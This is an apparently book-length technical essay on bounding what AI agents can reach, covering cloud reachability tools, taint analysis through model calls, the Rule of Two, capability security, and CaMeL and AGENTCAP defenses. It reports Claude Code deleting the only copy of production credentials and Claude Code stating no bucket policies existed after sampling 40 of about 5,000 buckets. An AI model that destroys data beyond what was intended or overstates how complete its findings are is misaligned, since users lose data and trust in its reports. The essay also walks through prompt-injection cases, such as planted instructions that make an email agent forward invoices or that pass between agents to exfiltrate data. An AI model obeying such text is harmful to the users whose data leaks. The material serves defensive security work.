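Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers automated tools for parts of this calculation. *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks*, by Backes, Bayless and colleagues, describes Tiros, which represents the behavior of AWS networks as more than 240 logical rules. Tiros combines these rules with a snapshot of a customer's network and passes the result to a general-purpose logic solver. One rule covers tunneling over SSH, a standard way of logging in to a remote machine. Under this rule, a machine can tunnel to another if it can connect to it directly, or if it can tunnel to a third machine that can tunnel to the target. Applying the rule repeatedly until it finds no new connections is the same kind of calculation as the one for the support agent.

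Tiros works from configuration alone and sends no packets. On 10,000 randomly selected snapshots from December 2018, the faster of its two main solvers took a median of 1.4 seconds. Performance on larger networks depended heavily on their structure. For one artificial network with 10,000 machines, the solver that was usually faster needed almost an hour, while the other took 81 seconds.

AWS customers can use the Tiros model through VPC Reachability Analyzer, as *Debugging Network Reachability with Blocked Paths* explains. The customer chooses a source and a destination, and the service shows the shortest path between them or identifies a component that blocks it, according to AWS's user guide, *Reachability Analyzer* (2026). To test a possible cut at a gateway or load balancer, the customer can exclude that component and run the analysis again. If another path appears, the cut is not sufficient.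 *Analyzing public cloud and hybrid networks* shows how another tool, Batfish, traces paths between a cloud network and a company's own data center.

A network path shows only that a request can arrive. Whether AWS accepts it depends on Identity and Access Management (IAM), the system that holds its access policies. Some policies are attached to a user or a role, which is an identity that people and programs can temporarily assume. Others are attached to a resource, such as a storage bucket. Organization-wide policies and permissions boundaries limit the permissions these policies can grant. An identity's effective permissions are what all the relevant policies allow together, and no single file lists them.

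*SkyEye* (2025) warns that leaving out any type of policy produces wrong answers. For example, a bucket's own policy may give access to an identity in another account, even if the policy attached to that identity looks restrictive. The paper also criticizes tools that check one identity at a time, because an attacker may gain access by combining several.

Companies used to review access policies by hand or with tools that looked for familiar patterns, according to the AWS News Blog. In June 2025, AWS introduced a feature of IAM Access Analyzer that uses automated reasoning to find every user and role in an organization with access to selected storage buckets and databases (AWS, 2025). It analyzes the different types of policy together. The feature produces no findings above a limit of 70,000 users and roles, according to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*.

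Even a complete list of effective permissions contains only the direct edges. *TAC* (2023) examined more than 14,000 AWS operations and identified five ways in which an identity can use its existing permissions to gain new ones. For example, it might attach a new policy to itself, add itself to a group with wider access, or create a login key for another user. The fixpoint calculation represents each of the five ways as a rule that adds edges. An agent with just one such permission may be able to reach everything in the account.

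### Asking agents to map the cloud

A company could also give an agent read-only access to its cloud and ask it what a given identity can reach. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (Goldberg, Engelberg et al., 2026) tested this with 28 questions about a live AWS environment spanning several accounts. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra investigated through the AWS command line. A third system, Sola Security Brain, used the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 but could query an inventory and a graph of relationships that its makers had prepared.

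The researchers pooled the claims from all three systems' answers, and a language model weighted each claim by its importance for security. Sola's system covered 55% of the total weight, compared with 34% for Claude Code and 28% for Codex. Its lead was largest on questions about a whole population of resources. When asked to rank resources by blast radius, it scored 0.74, against 0.16 for Claude Code and 0.11 for Codex.

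Goldberg and colleagues work for Sola Security, and they did not test the coding agents with security-specific tools or instructions. Their scores also don't measure how much all three systems missed, because the pool contains only what at least one of them found. The comparison is less favorable to Sola on the question that matters most for a single deployment, which is what the company's riskiest role could reach. All three systems scored between 0.42 and 0.45 on that question. Each therefore left out more than half of the pool's value, which is a serious problem for a list that is supposed to be complete.

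One of Claude Code's answers shows how such a gap can escape notice. When asked which roles could read the company's storage buckets, Claude Code checked four groups of buckets and stated that no bucket policies existed. In a note below the answer, it disclosed that it had sampled 40 of roughly 5,000 buckets. In fact, 65 buckets had policies granting everyone read access (though other settings may have blocked some of it), and five outside accounts could read from buckets. The researchers call this pattern "sample-and-generalise" and saw it in both coding agents, but did not measure how often it occurs.

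### Missing edges and stale inventories

A missing edge is hard to notice because it makes a system look safer. An analyst can start looking for missing edges by checking what each tool leaves out. AWS's Reachability Analyzer considers only IPv4 addresses, so it will not find a route that exists only over IPv6. It also does not report connections created by traffic mirroring, which copies packets to another machine. If it cannot interpret a firewall rule, such as a list of permitted domains, it adds a message to the path details, which a customer who reads only the verdict will miss.

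Access logs provide an independent check on the graph. If a log records a successful access with no corresponding path in the graph, the graph is incomplete. The absence of such records is much weaker evidence that the graph is complete, because the agent may have access it has never used. For this reason, AWS does not consult access logs when it looks for resources open to outsiders. The company can also find gaps by removing an edge that should be the only route to billing, then sending a harmless test request. If the request still succeeds, the graph is missing another route.

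Some paths continue beyond what the analyst can see. When AWS finds that an outside account can read a bucket, it has no information about the users and roles in that account. The analyst can mark the account as a boundary and assume the worst about whatever lies behind it. Treating the account as the end of the path would understate the reach of any agent that can write to the bucket.

An inventory can also go out of date soon after someone makes it. AWS can take up to 30 minutes to update its findings on outside access after a policy changes. For one type of organization-wide policy, it doesn't analyze changes until the next periodic scan, which can be up to 24 hours later. An agent could receive new access, use it and finish its task before AWS updates the findings.

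The usual signs of a stale inventory are entries for machines that no longer exist, entries for replaced keys, and resources that appear in the logs but not in the graph. An inventory can become stale even when the deployment hasn't changed. For example, if a GitHub token covers every repository its user can access, its reach grows whenever a colleague shares another repository with that user. A company that recalculates reach only when it modifies the agent would miss this.

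## Tracing influence through the model and between agents

The support agent's access graph contained a path through the wiki to production because the coding agent might follow any instruction it found on a wiki page. In a worst-case graph, the analyst assumes the same of every model and connects everything the model reads to everything it can do. An analyst can often remove such connections in ordinary software by reading the code, but has no comparable way to establish from a model's weights that a given input cannot affect a given output.

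### A model call has no code to follow

Security engineers use taint analysis to check whether outsiders can misuse a program. The analysis marks outside data as tainted, follows it through the code, and raises an alarm if it reaches a sink, an operation that could do damage, such as starting another program. Whenever the code calls a function, the analysis needs a summary of which inputs affect the function's output. It normally gets this summary from the function's code.

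*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a flaw in OpenClaw, a popular personal AI assistant, to show where this fails. OpenClaw keeps a list of commands that it may run without asking, and the flaw let a disguised command get past the list. In the paper's example, an attacker sends a message containing a command that would print the computer's file of hashed passwords. OpenClaw inserts the message into a prompt. If the model responds by requesting the command, OpenClaw runs it and the file leaks.

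In the code, the message enters the prompt and the model's requests go to the function that starts programs, but nothing connects the two. CodeQL and Semgrep, two established analysis tools, never mark a model's output as tainted, so they miss any path that runs through the model. Marking every output as tainted would catch the flaw but produce many false alarms.

Searching the output for copied text would not solve the problem either, because, as *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out, a model may rewrite or summarize untrusted text, or use it to choose a later action. For example, an email about a late delivery might lead an agent to cancel an order without any of the email's words appearing in the cancellation. The paper's tool, NeuroTaint, looks for such influence after a run has finished. That helps an investigator, but a deployer also needs to know what could happen in future runs.

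### Labelling what the model does with its input

Xu and colleagues' method, PRISM, replaces the missing summary with observations. Programs usually build prompts from templates with placeholders that they fill in at run time. The researchers rebuilt prompts from open-source Python programs and ran them, producing 8,119 pairs of a placeholder and an output. Three language models then labelled what had happened to each placeholder's content, and a label counted if at least two of them chose it. Their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 0.72 on a smaller sample that two of the researchers also labelled.

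Most of the 25 labels describe how much of the input survives in the output. The output may repeat the input, paraphrase it, summarize it, reduce it to a signal such as a star rating, or show no trace of it. Other labels record the output's form, since a shell command is more dangerous than the same words in a paragraph that no program will run.

Only four labels can close a path. If L(p) is the set of labels on placeholder p, then

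p cannot reach the output ⇔ L(p) ⊆ {ignored, missing context, missing capabilities, policy refusal}

A star rating leaves the path open, because an attacker who can change the rating can affect whatever the program does with it. About 7% of the placeholders had only labels that close the path.

The test of PRISM used 353 combinations of a placeholder and a sink from 62 files. Three reviewers judged whether an attacker who controlled the placeholder could influence what reached the sink, and the majority said yes for 110 combinations. Marking every output as tainted catches all 110 but raises 243 false alarms. PRISM's best version found 93.6% of the real paths, and 72.5% of its alarms were correct. Those rates imply about seven missed paths and 39 false alarms, although the paper's discussion of errors gives 17 of each. PRISM's F1 score, which combines the two rates, was 81.7%, compared with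 47.5% for marking everything and 62.8% for the best model that judged the code without labels.

The closing labels account for only some of the roughly 200 false alarms that PRISM avoided, because a language model is then used to check the code for whether the model's output reaches the sink. Only 30 of the 353 combinations were labeled "ignored", and the other three closing labels were rarer, so the four together can account for at most a few dozen of the avoided false alarms. In a separate test on 295 files, dropping the code behind closed placeholders removed an average of only 1.1% of the code that fed the prompts.

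A closing label is also a claim about how the model behaves. For six OpenClaw flaws, PRISM flagged the vulnerable versions and cleared the patched ones. It cleared the patch for the password-file flaw because the model refused the request, but an attacker might get a different answer by rewording the message. The researchers also tried to reproduce other OpenClaw flaws, but found that safety training in the two models they used stopped those from working.

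Marking every output as tainted therefore gives an arrangement-only bound for the model call, while PRISM gives a behavior-aware bound that holds only if its labels are right. Xu and colleagues claim only that the method is sound relative to the labels. Those labels come from ordinary inputs, but an attacker will choose an unusual one. Thirty combinations had the label "ignored", some alongside other labels, and the reviewers decided that an attacker could reach the sink in four of them.

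### The lethal trifecta

Someone who connects ready-made tools to an agent is unlikely to label every prompt. Simpler tests avoid the need for labels by assuming that the model may obey any text it reads. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into sending them the private data.

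Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which combined all three. It could read public issues, which an attacker could have written, read private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed what it had read. Companies that sell finished AI products have usually responded to such attacks by blocking the ways data can be sent out. When users combine tools themselves, no vendor can do this for them.

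Many tools could contribute to such a combination. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers and found that 1,062 of the tools (8.7%) and 370 of the servers (27.2%) could play a part in this kind of theft. These figures count possible parts of a chain, so they do not show how many working agents have a complete one.

The trifecta covers only theft. An agent that can read web pages and delete files but cannot send data out passes the test, even though a planted instruction could make it delete the files. The test also ignores harm that involves no attacker, such as when Claude Code deleted the only copy of the production credentials. But it treats all private data alike, so it flags both a web-browsing agent that can read the user's recipes and one that can read a customer database.

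### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens two of Willison's properties. Access to private data now also covers access to sensitive systems, and external communication now also covers changing state, for instance by editing a file or making a payment. Meta says an agent should have no more than two of the three properties in one session until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent that needs all three without starting a new session, which would clear its context, should work under supervision, such as human approval of its actions.

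An email assistant could comply by reading mail only from trusted senders, or by working in a test environment with no sensitive data. It could also keep access to the whole inbox if a person checked each draft or if it wrote only to trusted recipients.

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule because it covers harmful changes as well as theft, but then added an objection. The rule treats an agent that takes untrusted input and can change things as safe if it has no access to sensitive systems or data, but such an agent can still do harm. For example, an attacker might get it to vandalize a public wiki.

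Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against mistakes or excessive privileges. One of its examples is a coding agent that changes production systems with few human checks. The agent complies with the rule because a filter keeps untrusted text out of its context. The filter does not limit the damage if the agent misunderstands a task or is misaligned. This agent also has more access to important systems than the travel and research assistants in Meta's other examples.

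The rule limits each session separately, so it can also miss a path that crosses sessions. Suppose an agent browses the web in one session and saves notes containing an attacker's text to a shared folder. In a later session, an agent with access to production reads the folder, which its deployer regards as internal. Each session has only two of the properties, but the attacker's text has reached production. Before calling a source trusted, the deployer needs to work out who can write to it, directly or through other programs, and the fixpoint calculation can do this.

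Meta allows an agent's capabilities to change within a session. The agent may browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Any attacker's text it read on the web is still in its context at that point, so it must also lose the ability to change those systems.

The rule also flags some harmless agents. An agent that reads customer reviews, looks up sales figures and can switch the lights in a meeting room has all three properties. Requiring a person to approve each use of the lights would waste time, and people who approve many trivial requests may stop reading them.

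### Searching for toxic flows

Toxic flow analysis, from Snyk's research division Invariant Labs (2025), turns this kind of check into a search. It draws a graph of the sequences in which an agent might use its tools, and labels each tool by how far its content can be trusted, how sensitive its data is, and whether it could send data out. It then scores sequences that would cause a security violation, which can happen even when every tool works as its designer intended. In one such sequence, the agent reads an attacker's text, then reads private data, and then sends that data to an outside address.

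Invariant Labs argues that an analyst must consider every combination of tools, because the model might choose any of them. An agent with 20 tools has 2²⁰ combinations, just over a million. The labels make the problem much smaller, because if the model can call its tools in any order and pass anything between them, a route for data theft exists whenever the tools together fill the trifecta's three roles. In this worst case, the analysis gives the same yes-or-no answer as the trifecta. It also names the tools involved, scores the routes so they can be ranked, and can use data from agents already in production. The consultancy Thoughtworks, in *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), called the technique promising but "still in its early stages".

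The accuracy of the labels limits the accuracy of the results. Snyk's current scanner, Agent Scan, starts the MCP servers on a user's machine, collects their tools' names and descriptions, and sends these to Snyk for analysis. A description may leave out something that the code does. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) found that a Cisco scanner that also judged tools by their descriptions labelled legitimately powerful tools as unsafe and missed dangerous flows inside the code. Any scanner that relies on descriptions risks the same errors.

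In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 10,121 MCP servers for chains of tools. For example, one tool may save a file that another later uses. An ordinary call graph doesn't show this link because neither tool calls the other. Their system reported 27,123 possible flaws, 8,422 of which involved chains. The researchers checked 20 of the chain reports in a sandbox and confirmed 19. When they ran only the last tool in each confirmed chain, the harmful effect never occurred, so testing the tools one at a time could have missed all 19. Because the system examines each server separately, it misses chains that appear only when a user connects several servers.

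### AgentSecGraph

Reading the code can also show that a tool that looks dangerous is harmless. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) compares three tools that can run commands. The first passes the agent's input straight to the command, the second replaces the input with a fixed value, and the third checks it against a list of permitted values. A scanner that looks only for command execution would report all three the same way.

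Cui's program, AgentSecGraph, traces backward through the code from each sensitive operation, such as running a command or writing a file. It looks for inputs that an agent could set and that might affect the operation, and for guards, such as a list of permitted values or a restriction on file paths. It stores what it finds in a small graph for each operation. The trace covers the code inside a tool and does not show how text the model read earlier might shape the tool's input.

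Cui ran the program on 67 public repositories of agent software with 37,542 source files. On a laptop, it took 51 minutes to find and analyze 23,866 sensitive operations. It found an input that might affect the operation in 41% of cases and a possible guard in 13%. The share with such an input ranged from 84% for writing files to less than 2% for controlling a browser. Some of that variation may come from the program itself, which traces values only locally and analyzes JavaScript and TypeScript less thoroughly than Python. A deployer therefore cannot assume that the 59% of operations with no detected input are safe.

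Finding a sensitive operation also doesn't establish that there is a vulnerability. Cui reproduced 22 sensitive behaviors from 13 of the repositories. One was a confirmed vulnerability and another was awaiting disclosure. The other 20 had protections or limits on their use that kept them from counting as vulnerabilities under the tested conditions. Cui didn't choose the 22 at random, so they can't be used to estimate the vulnerability rate for the whole collection, but they show how misleading a list of dangerous operations alone could be.

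In nine further cases, AgentSecGraph's full graphs preserved 91.1% of the relevant security context, compared with 20.0% for the operation alone and 40.0% for a simpler graph. Cui produced both reduced versions by deleting information, including all the guards, from the full graphs, so the comparison provides little evidence of how well the program finds vulnerabilities.

The most important information missing for a reach-based threat model is the privileges each operation would run with. AgentSecGraph found no explicit evidence of these in any repository. The same command tool might run in an empty container or on a laptop that holds production keys. Source code usually does not show which, so the analyst has to combine the graphs with an inventory of the actual deployment.

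### Influence between agents

Agents can also influence one another. *AgentFlow* (2026) traces dependencies through prompts, memory, tools and other agents in programs built with agent frameworks. But a company's agents may belong to different teams and share only a queue or a chat channel. Parisel works from the company's permissions instead of its code, and argues that least privilege is not enough because it limits each identity separately. For example, an agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access.

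In Parisel's influence graph, as in the support agent's access graph, an arc can run from an agent that writes something to one that reads it. Two agents that can exchange messages may influence each other in both directions, since even a reply to a delegated task can carry instructions back. To decide which of these links to keep, Parisel calculates how far apart the agents' actions are in the company's structure:

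d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

Here a and b are actions on two different resources, and D is the depth of the smallest organizational unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. F is the larger of the two resources' sensitivity multipliers, which range from 1 to 2. Parisel calls the result a "compositional blast radius", but it measures separation between actions, not the harm that is still possible under enforced controls.

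In Parisel's fictional company, the wire-transfer system belongs to Finance and the release manifest, a resource for software releases, belongs to Engineering. Both departments are part of Operations, which is at depth 1. Both resources have a multiplier of 1.75, so the distance is 1.75 × 2⁻³, or 0.21875. The same formula gives these distances for other pairs:

| Resources | Smallest shared unit | Depth | Distance |
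|---|---|---|---|
| Release decisions and requested release | Financial controls | 3 | 0.014 |
| Wire transfers and requested release | Finance | 2 | 0.055 |
| Wire transfers and release manifest | Operations | 1 | 0.219 |
| Corporate audit package and build attestation | Whole company | 0 | 0.875 |

Each step up the organization multiplies the distance by four, while sensitivity can at most double it. Two ordinary resources in different departments are therefore always farther apart than two highly sensitive ones in the same department, if both departments are at the same level. The distance between reading a resource and deleting it is zero, because both actions concern the same resource.

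For two agents that share a resource, the score is the largest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. In the example, one agent can write wire transfers and add entries to an authorization queue. The other can read the queue and the release manifest. The agents share only the queue, but their score is 0.21875 because of the distance between wire transfers and the release manifest. Parisel sets the example's threshold at this value, so the arc stays in the graph. For agents that exchange messages, the score uses all the actions of both.

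A company satisfies "least autonomy" under three conditions. It must have explicitly authorized every arc in the graph. No agent, counted together with all the agents it can influence, may have actions farther apart than a set budget. Finally, there must be no forbidden combinations of influence and approval. In one of these, an agent requesting access writes the evidence that another agent reads before approving the request, so the approval is hardly independent.

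The threshold keeps the graph manageable, but the graph is then no longer a worst-case bound. Consider an agent that reads a queue in Finance and writes to a build system in Engineering. Its score is close to zero both with a Finance agent that can write only to the queue and with an Engineering agent that only reads from the build system. With the threshold from Parisel's example, neither link appears in the graph. The agent in the middle also stays within the budget of 0.5, since its own actions are at most 0.25 apart. An instruction could therefore travel from Finance to Engineering in a company that meets every condition. A threshold of zero would restore both links, but it would also flag every pair of agents that share a queue or a channel, however harmless.

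Parisel describes the score as a "configuration-risk metric". It measures how a company has arranged its permissions, not observed harm. A reorganization could change the score without changing what any agent can do. The paper uses one invented company as its example and leaves testing the accuracy of the score's warnings to future work.

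## Capability-based security applied to agents

An analyst drawing an access graph usually has to piece together network routes, account policies, token scopes and any keys left in files. Capability-based security makes this easier by changing how programs get access. A program starts with no access and can use only the references it has received. Each reference is a capability, which both names a resource and grants its use. Miller and Shapiro trace the idea to a design for multi-user computers that Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn published in 1966. The system kept a list of capabilities for each computation. A program picked an entry by its position in the list and could not refer to anything outside it.

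### Access lists and ambient authority

Mainstream operating systems use access lists instead. Each file has a list of the accounts that may read or change it. When a program asks to open a file by name, the system checks whether the program's account is on the list. In the matrix that Harrison and colleagues used, an access list is one file's column and a list of capabilities is one program's row. Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that the two systems also differ in how programs name files and how access changes over time, which the matrix leaves out.

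Access lists usually refer to people's accounts, because administrators can keep track of people but not of every running program. A program therefore gets all the access of the person who runs it. This is ambient authority, access that applies to everything a program does, without the program choosing which right it is using. Miller and Shapiro illustrate it with two Unix commands that both copy a file:

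```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

The first command gives the program `cp` two file names. `cp` has to open the files itself, so it needs the power to open any file the user might name. In the second command, the user's shell opens the two files and gives the program `cat` an open connection to each. `cat` also runs with all the user's access, but it needs only those two connections. If the system took the rest away, `cat` could still do its job, and a bug in it could damage only the file it writes to.

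### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how ambient authority led Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, to lose its billing records. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about how people used the programming language in a file called STAT in a system directory, so the company gave it a license to write to any file in that directory. The directory also contained the billing records, in a file called BILL. One day a customer entered BILL as the name of the output file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output replaced the records.

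No simple check in the compiler would have fixed this. The compiler could not reject all output to other directories, because customers had good reasons to send it there, or all output to the system directory, because some people had legitimate access to it. Blocking only BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare then gave programs a way to state whether they were using their own access or the customer's, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of access. Hardy attributes the problem to the fact that the compiler acted for two parties and had no way to keep their permissions apart.

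With capabilities, the company would give the compiler a reference to STAT, and the customer would supply a reference to the output file. A customer without access to BILL would have no reference to supply, and typing its name would have no effect.

An agent that reads a hostile document while holding its user's credentials is in a similar position. When the email agent follows a hidden instruction to forward invoices, it uses the user's token to send them to an address the attacker supplied. The token permits sending, and the mail service cannot detect that the address came from an attacker, so it delivers the invoices.

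If the agent instead held a capability to send mail only to the company's accountant, it could not send mail to the attacker's address. But an agent is harder to secure than the compiler, because a model chooses among its capabilities partly based on what it has just read, which may include the attacker's instructions. A programmer can write the compiler so that it always uses the right reference for each job.

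*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of four common software packages for building agents: LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All four let developers choose which tools an agent can call, but none checks by default whether the values in a call are authorized. In a test with a simulated merchant, LangChain carried out a call that redirected payouts to an attacker's account.

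### Passing on, narrowing and revoking access

Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) lists three ways for a program to get a capability. It can create the resource itself, its creator can give it the capability at the start, or another program can pass one on. To give Bob access to Carol, Alice needs capabilities to both, since she has to send Bob the reference to Carol. Two groups of programs with no connection between them therefore stay unconnected, which Miller and Shapiro summarize as "only connectivity begets connectivity".

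Alice can share part of her access by writing a small program that holds her capability and accepts only some requests, then giving Bob a capability to that program. It might let him read a file but not change it, open only one folder on a disk, or do something only once. The same technique lets her revoke access, as with the Caretaker described earlier. If Bob has passed his reference to another program, Ted, then Ted loses access when Bob does, because Ted only had a reference to the Caretaker. Alice cannot recover any data that Bob or Ted has already copied.

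Critics have claimed that capabilities cannot be revoked. Miller and colleagues accept that this is literally true, since Bob keeps his reference to the Caretaker, but the reference stops being useful to him.

Critics have also claimed that capabilities cannot confine a program, often citing an argument that Boebert made in 1984. The argument concerns a system with two levels of secrecy, in which high-level programs may read low-level files but must not write to them, because they could leak secrets. Alice, a low-level program, has a capability to write to a low-level file and stores a copy of that capability in the file. Bob, a high-level program, reads the capability from the file and uses it to write secrets where low-level programs can read them. Miller and colleagues reply that this attack works only if programs can send capabilities anywhere they can send data. Nearly all capability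 systems keep capabilities separate from data, so Bob could read data from the file but could not get a capability from it.

This reply does not cover most of the credentials that agents use today. An API token is a string of characters, and usually any program that has it can use it. An agent that can read its own token can leak it in a web request or a chat. Miller and colleagues agree that Boebert's attack works when a system cannot tell capabilities from data, though designers can add protections against it.

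### Computing reach from references

In a capability system, the references themselves form the access graph, so the analyst doesn't have to work out which accounts, groups and policies combine to allow each access. New connections can appear only between programs already connected by a path. In the worst case, every program passes on everything it has, including references to itself, so the direction of the references stops mattering. The agent can then reach at most the connected part of the graph that contains it. Creating new programs doesn't let it reach other existing resources, because a program's creator can give it only capabilities the creator already has.

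The connected part may still be large, but the analyst can read the code of the small programs that narrow access and use their behavior to set a tighter bound.

In the earlier support agent example, the billing key that an employee pasted into the wiki would grant no access under a capability system, so the edge from the wiki to billing would not exist. The path through the tickets would remain because the automation worker would still need a capability to issue refunds.

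### CaMeL plans before it reads

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, introduced in 2025, brings some of these ideas to language models. Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that it builds on his earlier proposal to use two models. A planning model would call the tools but never see untrusted text, while a quarantined model would read the text but have no tools. This stops an attacker from adding steps to the plan, but the attacker can still change the data those steps use. Suppose the user wants to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, and the plan will send the document there.

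CaMeL closes this gap by tracking where each value comes from. If the user asks it to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder, the planning model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, uses the quarantined model to extract an address, and sends the reminder to that address. A custom interpreter runs the program and attaches to each value a record of its source and who may read it. The address came from an email, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted. If the mail tool's policy allows only known recipients, CaMeL can stop and ask the user before sending to anyone else.

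CaMeL calls these records capabilities, but unlike the references in a traditional capability system, they do not give their holder access to anything. They are labels that the interpreter checks before a tool call. They still share one important advantage with traditional capabilities, because the decision depends on the particular value and not just on whether the agent may send mail.

CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in tests, but often fails to complete the task. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL with its policies on 15 open-weight models, most of them small, using AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in office, chat, banking and travel tasks. Of 13,935 attacks, 20 succeeded against CaMeL and 2,322 against agents with no defense. When there was no attack, CaMeL completed 24.9% of tasks, while the undefended agents completed 59.4%. CaMeL also used about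 94,000 tokens per run, compared with 28,000 for the undefended agents.

Small models are a hard test for CaMeL because the planning model has to write working code. With eight of the 15 models, more than 15% of runs ended without an executable program. Xu and colleagues were also testing a competing defense of their own.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks in which a lead agent delegates work to four specialists. Putting every agent under CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data, so the agent could not add a step if a result showed that the task needed one.

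Peters-Gill and colleagues also adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents. They set no policies on data, so they tested only the separation of planning from reading. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL.

Every attack that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. In one demonstration, a user asks a lead agent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. A database agent fetches the records, which contain a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. Neither agent's planning model receives the instruction. But the lead agent puts the summary into its message to a notification agent, whose planning model treats the whole message as its user's request and adds a step that emails the data.

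The researchers closed this path by sending data between agents through a separate channel and making the interpreter block any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded after that. The change lowered task completion in the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points on average. CaMeL's interpreter can still miss some indirect dependencies, such as when an untrusted value determines whether the program changes another value.

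CaMeL also makes agents slower and more expensive. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens on the median AgentDojo task. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, and the quarantined model can take more than ten seconds to process ten emails. Reusing safe plans and reading structured data with ordinary code cut token use and delay by up to half in internal tests.

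### AGENTCAP checks each call

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a design for agents that use MCP. It lets the model read untrusted text and change its plan as it goes, but checks every tool call the model proposes. The model states a purpose with each call, and a policy engine, which is ordinary software, checks the call against rules written by the deployer. If the call passes, the engine issues a signed token for one kind of action on one resource. The token is tied to the agent and the session, expires at a set time, and can be used only a limited number of times. A separate gateway checks the token before forwarding the call to the tool.

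In the researchers' banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds, works once, and requires the agent to already hold a token for reading the balance. The policy also protects the recipient's name, so the engine refuses a payment if the name appears only in untrusted text, such as a transaction note an attacker could have written, but allows it if the name is also in the user's request.

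An agent can pass a token to another agent in the same session if the policy allows it. The new token must satisfy:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

Here a is the action, r the resource, b the number of uses, e the expiry time and d the number of times the token can still be passed on. Primes mark the values for the new token. The new token cannot outlast the original or allow more uses, and every chain of agents must eventually end. These tokens are strings, but the gateway checks which agent is presenting one, so another agent cannot use a stolen copy. The scheme is less flexible than Alice's small programs because an agent cannot turn a token for a whole folder into one for a single file.

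The policy can also forbid an agent from holding certain tokens together, such as one for reading customer data and one for sending messages outside the company. AGENTCAP includes a program that checks these rules before deployment. For a customer-service policy with eight kinds of token, it examined all 28 pairs and found that no permitted pair combined access to sensitive data with external communication. It also found that the policy mistakenly set conflicting conditions for deleting a customer, which no agent could ever meet.

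This check covers tokens that an agent holds at the same time. If expired tokens don't count, an agent could read the customer data with one token, let it expire, and then get another for sending messages while the data is still in its context.

Suresh and Gao tested AGENTCAP on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another prompt-injection benchmark, with these results:

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without → with AGENTCAP | Tasks completed under attack, without → with AGENTCAP |
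|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 69.9% |

When there was no attack, AGENTCAP lowered task completion by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. Its checks added a median delay of less than 0.2 milliseconds per operation.

This loss is much smaller than CaMeL's, but the tests used different models and policies. Suresh and Gao wrote each AgentDojo policy from the tool descriptions and the benchmark's list of user tasks, then left it unchanged during the tests. A company would find it harder to write a policy for users who might ask for anything. Suresh and Gao also ran each test only once and did not include attackers who adapt to the defense.

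The zeros for GPT-5.4 depend partly on how the model behaved, because the same policy did not block every attack on GPT-4o in the same benchmarks. Some of the successful attacks used values that the policy did not protect or sources that it had not labeled as untrusted. Others only needed the model to give a certain text answer, which AGENTCAP does not control.

A mistaken refusal could restrict an agent long after it happens. AGENTCAP gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 by default and falls to 0.56 after one refusal. Each normal result raises the score by 1% of the gap between it and 1. The banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so under these rules a single mistaken refusal would block payments until the agent had produced 79 normal results.

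### Valid access, broad tokens and the choice of grants

A capability limits what an agent can access, but the agent can still use that access badly. When Claude Code deleted the only copy of the production credentials, the file was in the directory the user had asked it to clean up. A capability restricted to that directory would have allowed the deletion. AGENTCAP's stated purposes don't solve this problem, because the model generates them, and a manipulated model can generate a permitted one.

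Existing services, such as GitHub with its classic tokens, make it difficult to give an agent narrow access. Habitat Chronicles recommends wrapping such services in small programs that offer only part of what they can do. A company could keep its GitHub token in a wrapper that only lets the agent read issues in one repository. This fails if the agent can get the token another way, such as by using a shell to read the file where the company stores it. Suresh and Gao assume that an attacker cannot bypass their gateway. Hardy was skeptical of adding capabilities to older mechanisms, and thought the resulting systems sometimes suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained.

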